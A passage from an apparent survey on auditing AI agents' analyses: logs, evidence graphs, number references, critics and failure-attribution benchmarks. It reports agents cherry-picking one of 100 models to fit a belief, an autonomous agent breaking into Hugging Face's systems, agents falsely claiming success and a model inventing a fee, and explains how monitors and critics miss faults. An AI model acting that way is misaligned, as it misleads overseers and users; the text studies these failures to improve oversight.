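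Discarded analyses matter more, because an agent can choose which result to report. Miao and colleagues' agents fitted 100 models and reported one. A log of tool calls may not reveal the discarded analyses. If an agent writes one program that fits 100 models and prints only the best, the harness will record a single successful call, and a reviewer can discover the other 99 models only by reading the program.

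People can create a similar gap by rerunning the analysis. If the manager runs the agent in ten sessions and forwards only the one with the highest growth figure, that session's log may be flawless, but it won't show the other nine. A reviewer would need a list of all the sessions, preferably one that the manager can't edit.

A harness may also shorten or summarise a long result to fit the model's context. The log should then keep both versions, because a reviewer needs the full output to check the analysis and the shortened one to see what the model had to work with. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) does something similar with corrupted results. When a check detects a problem, the agent receives the raw result together with a receipt describing the problem.

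Operators can also lose records. Zorz quotes Brian Kuan, who wrote halo-record, on an autonomous agent that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 and took about 17,600 actions in five days. Kuan says the company reported that only some of the agent's logs were retrievable. Reviewers should treat claims that depend on missing records as undecidable rather than assume that nothing happened.

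### Standards and legal duties

Shared formats make it easier to combine records from different systems. PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. In the sales example, the table and the number 12.306 are entities, the calculation is an activity, and an agent is whoever or whatever is responsible for it, such as the finance department or the harness. Standard relations record that the calculation used the two totals and generated the percentage. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza and colleagues, 2025) extends this vocabulary to AI agents' prompts, model responses and tool calls. Such a format can represent the path from the table to the answer, but it doesn't ensure that the entries are true.

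Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs that help identify risks and substantial changes to the systems, and monitor their operation. It lists minimum fields only for certain biometric identification systems, and it doesn't require hash chains, outside witnesses or enough detail to recompute a number. Some private standards go further. Kuan says AIUC-1 now requires tamper-evident logging while an agent runs.

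The logging duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for the Annex I products, as *The National Law Review* reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

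An agent that only calculates sales growth would almost certainly not count as high-risk, so its operator would have no duty under Article 12 to keep a log. For high-risk systems, the Act generally requires companies to keep logs for at least six months. That is too short for many year-on-year comparisons. A company that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have the record behind this year's 462.7 when it used that figure to calculate next year's growth.

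## Linking each claim to the evidence for it

The fourth condition is that the recorded results justify what the agent claims. A log can be true and complete without meeting this condition. For example, the manager's log does not support the agent's claim if the agent attributes the growth to new prices.

In a long run, a reviewer may not know which of several hundred entries is supposed to support a given sentence. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) note in *LEDGER* that a reviewer with a flat record has to work out these connections by hand, which takes more effort as sessions get longer. Several systems therefore record the connections as well as the events.

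### How VeriGraph builds the links

*VeriGraph*, published in June 2026, describes an agent that builds a graph of its evidence while it analyses data. The graph has two kinds of node. Data nodes are the source files and the variables that the agent's Python code computes from them. Claim nodes are sentences. Three kinds of edge connect the nodes:

- *E*_comp ⊆ *V*_data × *V*_data links a variable to the data behind it.
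- *E*_ground ⊆ *V*_data × *V*_claim links a sentence to the variables it reports.
- *E*_derive ⊆ *V*_claim × *V*_claim links a conclusion to its premises.

Here *V*_data is the set of data nodes and *V*_claim is the set of claim nodes. No edge runs from a claim back to data, and the graph contains no loops, so following the edges backward from an answer always ends.

The software traces variables automatically. After each piece of code runs, it compares the variables before and after to find the new or changed ones. It then examines the code to find which variables each one depends on. It keeps the code instead of storing these dependencies. To check a variable, a reviewer reruns the code up to the point where the variable was defined.

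The agent has to create the other edges itself, using two operations. "Bind" turns a variable into a claim. The agent supplies a sentence with a placeholder, such as "Third-quarter revenue grew {g}%", and names the variable to put there. The software inserts the variable's value and saves a copy of that value. It rejects any sentence without a placeholder. "Infer" draws a conclusion from existing claims. The agent lists the premises, states the conclusion and explains the reasoning. The software checks that the premises are existing claims and that the text isn't empty, but it doesn't check whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

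When the agent submits an answer, it marks one or more claims as final. The software follows the edges backward from those claims and keeps only the nodes it reaches. For a short question, the final claim is the answer. For a report, a language model is instructed to rewrite the final claims as prose and use nothing else, though it could still add an unsupported sentence.

### The graph for the sales question

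The manager's question produces a small graph. The last row adds the unsupported claim about prices.

| Node | Type | Content | Built from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales table | Data | The source file | None |
| last_year | Data | 412.0 | Sales table |
| this_year | Data | 462.7 | Sales table |
| growth | Data | 12.306 | last_year, this_year |
| C1 | Claim, by bind | Third-quarter revenue grew 12.3% | growth |
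| C2 | Claim, by infer | New prices caused the growth | C1 |

A reviewer can trace C1 through the growth variable and the two totals to the sales table, and can trace C2 to the same table through its premise, C1. *VeriGraph* calls a conclusion verifiable if a reader can trace every claim in it back to raw data. C2 passes this test even though nothing in the table supports it, so the paper separately assesses whether the evidence supports a claim.

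The graph still makes the problem much easier to find. It shows that C2 has a single premise, which doesn't mention prices. To support C2, the agent would need at least the prices and the number of units sold in both years. The increase could have come entirely from higher average prices, but if the company had sold 12.3% more units at unchanged prices, C2 would be false.

Claims made with bind can also be wrong, because the software checks that a variable exists but not whether the sentence describes it correctly. *VeriGraph* includes an analysis of 138,236 payments as an example of a long report, and the analysis seems to contain such a mistake. One claim gives fee rates of 10% to 99%, with a mean of 54.3%. Card fees are normally a few percent at most, so the agent probably took correct numbers from a column in hundredths of a percent and labeled them as percentages.

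The same report draws the doubtful conclusion that three results "independently" identify risky payments: a dispute rate of 42.28% for transactions with code G, 10.65% for credit cards, and 10% for one merchant's payments through one card network. But the dispute rate was 0.00% for every other code and for payments without a credit card, so nearly every dispute involved both code G and a credit card. The three results therefore largely count the same disputes. A reader can see this from the premises listed in the graph, but would have trouble seeing it from the conclusion alone.

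Tracing can also stop before it reaches the original data. In the abbreviated code for a smaller example, about which warehouse to restock, the agent types the inventory figures into its program. The graph leads back only to those typed figures, so a reviewer would still have to compare them with the original table.

### Training an agent to leave good evidence

VeriGraph's main version uses Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. It first learned from roughly 40,000 examples that a larger Qwen model had generated. Some examples covered a single step, such as the next piece of code, and others covered a whole analysis. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward in three parts:

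*R* = 0.40 *R*_process + 0.15 *R*_infer + 0.35 *R*_outcome

*R*_process is the share of the agent's actions that ran without errors. *R*_infer is the average score of its inferences, each of which GPT-4o mini scores separately on whether the conclusion follows from the premises. *R*_outcome is GPT-4o mini's 0-to-3 score for the submitted answer, divided by 3. There is also a penalty for failing to submit an answer and an adjustment for excessive length.

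The judge is specifically instructed to reject speculative causal claims, so it should give C2 a score of −1. If all the code ran and the answer still received full marks, the reward would be 0.40 + 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.60. It would have been 0.75 with no inference, and 0.90 with a sound one, which the system caps at 0.80. The penalty is modest, and an agent can get a good average with safe, trivial inferences.

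This judge works only during training. When someone uses the finished agent, no separate check examines C2 before release.

### Grounding Rates

*VeriGraph* measures support with the Grounding Rate. A language model splits each answer into minimal factual claims. Software then searches the evidence that the system exposes and picks out the passages most relevant to each claim. A second model call decides whether those passages are sufficient. If *C*ᵢ is the set of claims in answer *i*, and *s*(*c*) is 1 for a supported claim and 0 otherwise, then

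Grounding Rate = Σᵢ Σ_{*c* ∈ *C*ᵢ} *s*(*c*) / Σᵢ |*C*ᵢ|

"Revenue grew 12.3% because of new prices" contains two claims. If the judge accepted only the percentage, the rate for this answer would be 50%.

The table compares VeriGraph with agents that use a plain Python tool. The overall score combines the four benchmarks described earlier.

| System | Grounding Rate | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
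| VeriGraph, 8 billion parameters | 87.61% | 73.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.52% | 72.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.17% | 64.98 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 74.16% | 71.17 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 73.57% | 73.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.52% | 62.35 |

VeriGraph's Grounding Rate is 9.09 points higher than that of GPT-5.4, which has the highest rate among the other agents. The paper's text gives a lead of 14.04 points over the strongest of those agents, but that is the gap to Claude 4.5 Opus, which had the best overall score among them but not the best Grounding Rate. None of these is among today's leading models, and newer ones may leave fewer claims unsupported.

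The comparison with Qwen3-8B is more informative about the method because VeriGraph uses the same underlying model. The difference is 28 points, though it reflects the extra training as well as the graph. Ablations separate some of these effects.

| Variant | Grounding Rate | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 87.61% | 73.68 |
| Without single-step examples | 72.33% | 69.34 |
| Without whole-analysis examples | 95.01% | 37.78 |
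| Without reinforcement learning | 85.29% | 70.42 |
| Reinforcement learning on the answer only | 76.46% | 65.35 |
| 4 billion parameters | 69.41% | 68.28 |
| 14 billion parameters | 88.67% | 75.52 |

The variant with the highest Grounding Rate had no examples of whole analyses to learn from. It learned to write well-supported claims but not to combine them into a solution, and its score on TableBench fell from 73.58 to 6.22. The Grounding Rate counts only the claims an agent makes, so an agent that reported only last year's total to the manager would score 100%, despite leaving out most of the answer.

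Most of the gain in grounding came from learning by example. The full reward added just 2.3 points to the Grounding Rate, while rewarding only the answer reduced it by 8.8 points. Training agents to give correct answers may therefore not lead them to give good evidence. The version with 4 billion parameters received the same training, but its claims were still less well grounded than those of the GPT and Claude agents, which had no graph.

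#### How the judging affects the comparison

For an ordinary agent, the judge receives the whole run as evidence, including the model's thoughts, its code and the results. For VeriGraph, it receives only the claim nodes connected to the final answer, each of which is a sentence the agent wrote or approved.

This creates a risk of circularity. A final claim made with bind comes directly from data, so it has no earlier claims behind it. The judge can find support for it only if the evidence includes the claim's own node, and then the judge is comparing a sentence with itself or a close paraphrase. Both C2 and the claim that fees run from 10% to 99% could pass this way. The Grounding Rate is therefore a more reliable measure of whether an answer agrees with the graph than of whether the graph agrees with the data.

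The search may also favour VeriGraph. It ranks passages by shared numbers, shared words and exact matches, which should work better on a short list of sentences than on a long record of code and output. It may therefore have missed support for some of the ordinary agents' claims. But a human reviewer would have much the same difficulty, so evidence that is easy to search is a real advantage.

*VeriGraph* tested the judging by giving 50 samples to two models, which mostly produced the same or similar Grounding Rates. This is some evidence that the results don't depend on which model is the judge, but both models could make the same mistake. A better test would have people trace a sample of claims back to the source files. The judge could also be given the code and values behind each claim node, which would let it catch a wrong unit.

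### Adding links after the work is done

VeriGraph requires an agent that can call bind and infer. LEDGER works with an ordinary agent, because a separate program observes the session and builds the graph from its records. Kim and colleagues tested LEDGER on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The program uses fixed rules to copy the session's transcript and extract records of messages, tool calls, results and files. A second language model then groups the records into units of work and larger phases, and draws labelled edges between them. For example, a script "produces" a table, a later test "checks" it, and the table "supports" a sentence in the report. A reviewer can start from that sentence, follow the edges to the table and open the original output.

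In one of two case studies, an agent cleaned hourly air-quality data and reported the daily pattern of each pollutant. Its first script failed because an optional software package was missing. LEDGER linked the final report to its plot and tables, and from there to the failed run, the repair and the successful rerun. In the other case, an agent added a function to a software library and reported that its tests had passed. Its final message showed only one successful test run, but the graph showed that the first run had checked the main behaviour and a later run had checked a special case the agent added after the first.

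LEDGER's edges depend on another model's interpretation rather than on the working agent's account of what it used. This is an advantage over VeriGraph, where the agent lists its own premises. But the other model could still draw a "supports" edge from the 12.3% to the claim about prices, and that edge would look exactly like a sound one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, and they keep the original records visible so that reviewers can check the links. They have not yet measured how often the links are right or whether a second pass over the same session would produce the same graph.

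### Numbers inserted by reference

A narrower approach prevents a model from writing numbers itself. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced SymGen, in which the model writes the name of a data field wherever a value belongs. Ordinary software then replaces the name with the value. The model might write "Revenue rose from {{last_year}} to {{this_year}}", and the reader would see "Revenue rose from 412.0 to 462.7", with each number linked to its cell in the table. A reference can also contain a simple calculation, so the model could insert the growth rate as a formula.

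Linking numbers to their sources after the text is written, by searching for matching values, works poorly because the same number often appears in several places. In 20 summaries of basketball games, the researchers judged more than 99.5% of SymGen's references correct, whether it used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Matching values afterwards identified the right field only 35% to 46% of the time.

A sentence can be wrong even when its references are correct. If this year's total fell to 400.0, the template above would produce "Revenue rose from 412.0 to 400.0", because the numbers update with the data but the word "rose" is fixed. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 write obituaries of scientists from records that included altered facts. References made little difference to accuracy. When the model had no examples to follow, accuracy was 71.8% with references and 69.1% without them. When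 it had two examples, accuracy was 78.6% with references and 79.3% without them.

In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), the model writes the number and the display program checks it. Each database value comes with an identifier, which the model must attach when it quotes the value. The display program compares the quoted number with the database value under a stated rule, which may require an exact match or allow rounding. It marks only numbers that pass, and the model can't fake a mark by writing "verified", because the program ignores such text. In a demonstration, the database gave economic growth in the Philippines as 5.69201612823412% and the model wrote 5.69%. The reader saw a warning because the rule required an exact match.

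The method doesn't yet cover the manager's 12.3%. The two totals have identifiers, but Solatorio leaves ratios and other calculated values to future work. The percentage tool could issue an identifier with its result, and 12.3 would then match 12.306 after rounding. The method also compares only values. If the model wrote that last year's revenue was 462.7 and attached the identifier for this year's total, the number would still receive a mark, and a reader would have to open the details to notice the wrong year.

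| Method | What makes the link | What the software ensures | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriGraph | The agent, while it works | The variables and premises exist | The description of a number, or an inference |
| LEDGER | A second model, from the session's records | The original records remain available | Any link between a record and a claim |
| SymGen | The model, while it writes | The value comes from the named field | The choice of field and the words around it |
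| Proof-Carrying Numbers | The model, while it writes | The displayed number matches the identified value | The choice of value and the words around it |

All four methods help far more with a number, such as "12.3%", than with an explanation, such as "because of new prices". The number has a definite source that software can look up, but somebody has to judge whether there is enough evidence for the explanation.

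### Support and dependence

Even a perfect link between a claim and its evidence shows only that the recorded results justify the claim. It doesn't show that the model used those results, in the sense that changing one would change its answer.

A claim can have support without dependence, or dependence without support. If the model took a figure from a rumour, the log can still support that figure even though the figure doesn't depend on it. The model might have made the claim about prices only because the tool showed strong growth, in which case the claim would depend on a result that doesn't support it.

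Researchers have studied this difference most closely in citations. Many systems search for documents and add them to a model's prompt, and the model cites them in its answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if its source supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on that source. They found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, often because the model had attached a document that matched what it had learned in training.

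Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with an additional control and found a lower rate, about one citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. They also examined three search agents trained by rewarding correct answers. These agents cited unfaithfully about as often as the model they came from, and one was slightly worse. Rewarding only the answer also failed to improve support in VeriGraph's ablations, so correct answers seem to be a poor training signal for both faithful citation and support.

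*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone can't reveal whether a citation is faithful, and that researchers must look inside the model. This is true of a single ordinary run, since a model could report 12.3% from either a rumour or a calculation. But an experimenter can learn more by changing the evidence and running the model again.

#### Altering a result to see whether the answer follows

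Suppose an experimenter changes the percentage tool's result from 12.306 to 15.306 before it reaches the model. If the model answers 15.3%, it relied on the tool. If it still answers 12.3%, it may have ignored the tool or checked the result against the totals and rejected it.

The experiments by Yang and colleagues with altered calculations are of this kind. When the altered number kept its sign, which made the error harder to notice, the models adopted roughly half of the false numbers, even on problems they had solved correctly without a tool. They relied more on web searches, adopting 68.0% of plausible false answers. They relied on tools most for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to know already.

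In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) ran a similar test on agents that analyse tables. In one task, the source table shows that Store B had the highest revenue, at $450,000, but the altered tool result attributes that amount to Store A. The agent can still open the correct table. Across 118 tasks and three agent frameworks, GPT's success rate fell from 92–99% to 59–67%. In one framework, success on numerical tasks fell from 100% to 32% for GPT-5.4-mini and to 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The main tables had at most 12 rows, so the agents could have found most of the errors by reading the tables.

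If an agent names Store A, its log fully supports that answer. Tao and Yin therefore distinguish answers that agree with the returned results from answers that agree with the source data. Checking helped when only one result was false, because a second attempt could reach the correct data. When later results could also be false, some agents checked, received another false result and adopted it. A reviewer who saw two matching entries might easily have accepted the false result too.

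These experiments measure how well agents resist bad tools as much as how far they rely on good ones. An agent that ignored every tool would score very well, so *When Tools Lie* (2026), a study of mathematical agents, also records how often agents distrust correct results. A cleaner test of dependence would change the source table but not the tools. An agent that uses the evidence should then report the new growth rate, and it would have no reason to distrust the result.

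Inferences need a different test. *Project Ariadne* (2026) proposes replacing one step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and letting the agent continue from there. For example, an experimenter could change C1 to "Third-quarter revenue fell 12.3%". If the agent still concluded that new prices had caused growth, its conclusion would not depend on C1, even though C1 was presented as a premise.

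All of these tests show only what the agent does in an altered run, when the evidence may conflict with its memory. In the original run, the evidence and the model's memory may have agreed, and it may have used both.

### Whether an auditor needs dependence

There is a good argument that support is enough. An auditor has to decide whether the record justifies a claim, and how the author reached the claim doesn't affect this. Mathematicians accept a valid proof even if its author guessed the theorem years earlier. Support is also easier to check than dependence, because an outsider can assess it from the record, while testing dependence requires new runs and control over the tools.

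The usual reply is that someone who already has an answer tends to look for evidence that fits it. Suppose the manager mentions a rumour of 12.3% growth. The agent first subtracts the 20.0 of refunds and gets 7.5%. It then tries the unadjusted totals, gets 12.3% and submits that. Every step from the sales table to the answer is sound, but the agent chose the calculation because it matched the rumour. The agents in Miao and colleagues' study did much the same when they picked one of 100 statistical models to suit a belief they had been given.

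VeriGraph's final graph would make this harder to notice. The software keeps only the nodes that lead to the submitted answer, which excludes the 7.5%. The discarded calculation would remain in the saved code, but a reviewer who read only the graph, and not the full log, would miss it.

The reply is convincing about selective evidence, but a test of dependence wouldn't solve the problem. An agent that tries five definitions of growth and reports the highest result still depends on its tools at every step, and its answer would change if the data did. A reviewer can detect the selection only with a record of the other four results. Support is therefore enough for a claim whose formula was fixed beforehand, such as growth between two agreed totals. When the agent could choose among several analyses, the reviewer also needs to see the ones it rejected.

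Dependence on the table matters more to someone deciding whether to use the agent again. If the model took this quarter's figure from a rumour that happened to be right, it may repeat next quarter's rumour even if that one is wrong. A company that plans to run the agent every quarter should change some totals in a test copy of the table and see whether the answers change.

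## Critics that review the agent's steps

Many systems use a critic to judge whether the evidence justifies an explanation such as "because of new prices". A critic usually receives the question, some or all of the agent's steps, and the tool results. It returns a verdict, often with a reason and a suggested correction. TS-Agent's critic runs after every action, when a mistake is still easy to fix. Other critics run once at the end and can compare the answer with the whole run.

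Critics differ most in how independent they are of the agent.

| Kind of critic | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Same model in another role | The agent's own model gets a new prompt telling it to look for faults | It may repeat its own misunderstanding |
| Different model | Another model reads the same steps | The agent's reasoning may persuade it |
| Evidence only | A model sees the claim and the results, but not the agent's reasoning | It can't question evidence that nobody collected |
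| Own tools | A model runs its own queries on the data | It costs more and has to know what to look for |

Suppose the agent passes the two totals to the percentage tool in the wrong order and gets −10.957. Any of these critics could notice that 462.7 is larger than 412.0, so growth can't be negative, and tell the agent to check which total is the old value. The agent would then call the tool again and get 12.306.

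The critic then reviews the corrected run. It approves the answer because the arguments are in the right order, both totals are for the third quarter, and 12.306 rounds to 12.3. But this year's total still includes 20.0 of refunded sales, which the log doesn't mention. A critic that only reads the log would have to raise the possibility that the two totals weren't comparable. With its own tools, a critic could find the refunds and calculate the correct 7.5%, but only if it searched for them.

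### Self-correction without outside feedback

Two methods from 2023 established the basic pattern, and *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) summarises both. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, a model alternates between giving feedback on its output and revising it. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, the agent reuses written feedback in later attempts.

The same year, Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks when asked to correct themselves without outside feedback, such as search results or error messages. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) explains that if a model fixes its program after seeing an error message, this doesn't show that it could have found the mistake alone.

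Newer results are more mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested correction methods on common-sense questions, mathematics and programming. The methods could raise accuracy, especially on complex reasoning, but reasoning models gained little and took much longer. Some of the methods used outside feedback, so these results don't overturn the 2023 finding. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a study by Li in which weaker models fixed a larger share of their own mistakes than stronger models. The stronger models' mistakes were more fundamental and harder to fix. If that holds generally, self-review will help least with the errors that remain in the best models' work.

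#### Finding an error and fixing it

In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) measured separately whether a critic finds errors and whether the model then fixes them. Their auditor, GPT-4o, checks whether the steps in a model's reasoning support its conclusion, without access to the correct answer.

They first gave six models 500 school mathematics problems with a confident but wrong hint. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B correctly worked out that 20 + 25 = 45, then answered 50 to match the hint. The auditor pointed out the contradiction, and the model changed its answer to 45. Overall, the hints reduced Llama's accuracy from 96.2% to 90.2%, and a firmly worded audit raised it to 96.6%. The other models also improved by 2.6 to 5.8 percentage points.

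Reviewing the reasoning may not explain all of the improvement, because in the published example the auditor also told the model not to prioritise hints, which might have helped on its own. With a politely worded audit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly less accurate than with no audit, at 94.4% against 95.4%. But the two audits differed in more than tone. In the example of the polite audit, the auditor repeated the wrong hint, and Claude invented a fee to justify it.

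Critique was less effective on 1,000 questions about cause and effect. The auditor detected between 77% and 91% of the errors, depending on the model, but about half of the detected errors remained after revision. The models also abandoned between 21% and 32% of their correct answers. Only Llama and Claude clearly gained, by 9.7 and 8.0 points, while GPT-4o lost 2.2. In 51 cases, no form of audit helped any model, because the reasoning was coherent but wrong. The missed refunds are a similar error, since every step from the two totals to 12.3% is consistent.

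#### Repairing the reasoning before acting

In Yuan and colleagues' system, SAVER, a critic checks an agent's reasoning before the agent acts on it. SAVER generates four chains of reasoning from different perspectives and selects two to audit. It checks for six types of fault, including missing assumptions and circular reasoning, and edits only the faulty steps. It repeats the process for up to ten rounds.

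SAVER produced reasoning traces with no detected faults 81.4% of the time on HotpotQA with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 24.9% for ordinary chain of thought. Neither the audit nor the repairs made the answers more accurate. SAVER got 43.7% exactly right, compared with 43.8% without the audit and 44.0% without the repairs.

The cleaner reasoning is also less impressive than it looks, because the system repaired its reasoning to satisfy the same auditing protocol that scored the results. Independent human ratings of the repaired reasoning would be much better evidence.

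### Choosing between several agents

Some systems have several agents answer the same question and need a way to pick one answer. They often take a majority vote or ask a model to judge the full solutions. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, propose a critic called AgentAuditor that concentrates on the points where the agents disagree:

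1. Software splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges matching steps, which produces a tree with a branch wherever the agents diverge.

2. At each split, the auditor receives the shared steps so far and the next few steps on each branch.

3. The auditor chooses the branch with the best support, judging its facts, logic and assumptions, and continues along it to an answer.

Suppose two agents use 462.7 as this year's total and a third subtracts the refunds. A majority vote would select the first two agents' answer, 12.3%. AgentAuditor would compare the two treatments of refunds and might select the third agent's answer, 7.5%. If all three agents had missed the refunds, the tree would have no branch there, so AgentAuditor would have nothing to compare.

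The table shows how often each method chose the right answer on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | Majority was right | Majority was wrong, but a minority was right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| Model judging full solutions | 89.6% | 6.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% |

Across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks, AgentAuditor was on average about 3.2 points more accurate than majority voting. The ordinary judge did slightly worse than voting in three of the four systems. The comparison doesn't show how much of AgentAuditor's advantage comes from the tree, because the researchers also trained the auditor not to favour popular answers.

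The models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the stronger ones benefited less. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor added between 3.3 and 4.1 points with the weakest model and 0.4 to 0.7 with the strongest. It used 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for the ordinary judge. A person checking its choice would also have less to read, since they could look at the same short comparison.

### Critics that check evidence

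Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows that a critic's score can be misleading if the critic doesn't see the agent's steps. Mohammadi inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with four types of fault, depending on the type. It couldn't have detected these faults, because they left the reply unchanged and the judge received the same text for the faulty run as for the correct one. It was flagging many runs, whether or not they contained a fault. When told to check each step, the same model caught every fault of these types and flagged none of 100 correct runs.

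#### A judge with an evidence package

Agents that install and run software tools often stop too early, for example after a tool has displayed its help page. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026) built an agent and used a judge to review its claims of success. The judge is the same model as the agent, with a separate prompt. The harness gives it summaries of each stage, recent outputs and the locations of the result files, but not the agent's reasoning. The judge checks that the tool ran on the right project and produced real results. If it rejects the claim, it gives a reason and the agent continues.

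The researchers then removed or replaced the judge and checked the results by hand. The counts below are calculated from their percentages for 35 tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent.

| Judge | Successes claimed | Successes confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, same as the agent | 34 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31 | 28 |
| None | 27 | 24 |

The agent completed seven more tasks with its usual judge than without one. But in every set-up, three of its claims of success were false, so a user who saw only the claim would have hardly more reason to trust it with a judge (91% true) than without (89%). The agent also claimed fewer successes without a judge, which is odd because a judge can only make success harder to claim. Each set-up ran only once, so chance may explain part of these differences, including the apparent disadvantage of using a different model as judge.

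The experiment doesn't show whether hiding the agent's reasoning helped, because it didn't include a version in which the judge saw both the reasoning and the evidence.

#### A critic that runs its own queries

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic called SAURON that investigates whether an agent met a given list of requirements. One model queries the agent's trace and the final files, then proposes claims, each with a source. Software checks exact values, and a separate model call checks claims that need interpretation, using only the claim and the cited passage. SAURON accepts a verdict only if verified claims support it, and attaches a receipt listing them.

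In a worked example, an agent updates a spending report and replies that it is done. Amazon spending is $1,147 in the report but $1,832.48 in the account data the agent retrieved, so SAURON marks the requirement that the two figures match as unmet.

The researchers tested SAURON on 100 personal-assistant runs with 2,586 requirements that people had already judged. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, SAURON identified unmet requirements with an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.92 for the next-best critic. The gap was larger for requirements about the agent's process (0.97 against 0.90), partly because the next-best critic didn't have access to the trace. But access to the trace didn't guarantee a high score, since another critic that had it scored only 0.52 overall.

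SAURON also caught 97% of the faults inserted into 637 runs and raised false alarms on 2% of the matching correct runs. If one run in 20 contained such a fault, about 72% of SAURON's alarms would be genuine. This is good enough to direct a reviewer's attention, though real faults may be harder to catch than inserted ones.

The list of requirements limits what SAURON can find. It would probably find the manager's mistake if the list included "both totals treat refunds in the same way", but not if the list only included "the growth rate matches the two totals". Someone who knows the business still has to think of refunds, but only once, when writing the list.

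#### Programs as critics

Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) replace the model critic with ordinary programs in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning as Python-like steps, each with a name, inputs and outputs. The steps don't run, but a program can search them for problems, such as a rule the model listed but never applied.

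On medical calculations based on rules, 14.0% of the traces failed a check that the model had evaluated each rule once. The model was right in 21% of the traces that failed and 47% of those that passed. A failed check was therefore a useful warning, although more than half of the traces that passed also had wrong answers. On calculations with formulas, 49% of traces failed an exact arithmetic check, yet their answers were right about as often as those of the traces that passed (84% against 83%). The benchmark allows small numerical differences, so many of these failures may have been harmless rounding.

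The researchers also flagged traces with unusual sequences of steps. On the rule-based task, the most typical third of the traces led to the right answer 57% of the time, compared with 32% for the least typical third. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the pattern reversed, though not significantly. An unusual analysis may deserve a closer look, but it isn't necessarily wrong.

### Locating the error in a long trace

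A critic saves a reviewer the most time if it can identify the step that went wrong. Two benchmarks test this ability. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 127 failed runs by teams of agents, each labelled with the agent and step that caused the failure. *TRAIL* (2025) has 148 traces with 841 labelled errors in reasoning, planning and execution.

On Who&When, methods have to name the exact step. The table gives the best original results alongside those that *FALAT* (2026) reports for Claude Sonnet 4 alone and for its own method, which searches the dependencies between steps.

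| Method | Automatically generated runs | Longer, hand-designed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best original result, 2025 | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| FALAT | 46.0% | 29.1% |

Even the best of these methods picks out the wrong step in most runs, although FALAT often comes within a few steps of the labelled step. A stronger model may not help much, since *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that closed-source models did only modestly better than much smaller open ones on the longer runs.

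Dividing up the work seems to help more. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, tested GPT-5.4 on TRAIL. When it read the whole trace at once, 29.2% of the steps it flagged in research tasks and 7.0% of those in programming tasks matched labelled errors. When it assessed each step separately and also ran checks on the whole run, the figures were 82.3% and 86.0%. The researchers work for Deepchecks, an evaluation vendor, so an independent replication would be valuable.

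These figures also don't measure how many errors the critic missed. Sanayei and colleagues use almost the same name, "location accuracy", for the share of labelled errors that a critic finds. A critic that flagged only one obvious error in each trace could score 100% on Madvil and colleagues' measure but very poorly on Sanayei and colleagues' measure.

#### Doubts about the labels

Madvil and colleagues found inconsistent labels in TRAIL. In one trace, an agent repeatedly called a tool with malformed arguments. The annotators blamed the tool call in steps 4 and 5 but the model's output in steps 6 and 7. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failed run can have several plausible causes, depending on what the agent should have done. Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark used in *DeFA* (2026), accepts more than one answer for some runs.

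Naagarajan and Streif (2026) report a more serious problem in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. In their tests, a rule that always names the last step as the point of failure, without reading the run, was correct between 67% and 96% of the time. Most of their agents had given up, and by convention such failures are labeled at the last step. When they replayed the runs, they could confirm a step that made success impossible in only 66 of 596 failures. On those 66, the last-step rule did little better than chance. They therefore recommend reporting how much a method outperforms such rules. Several published methods still clearly outperform them on other datasets.

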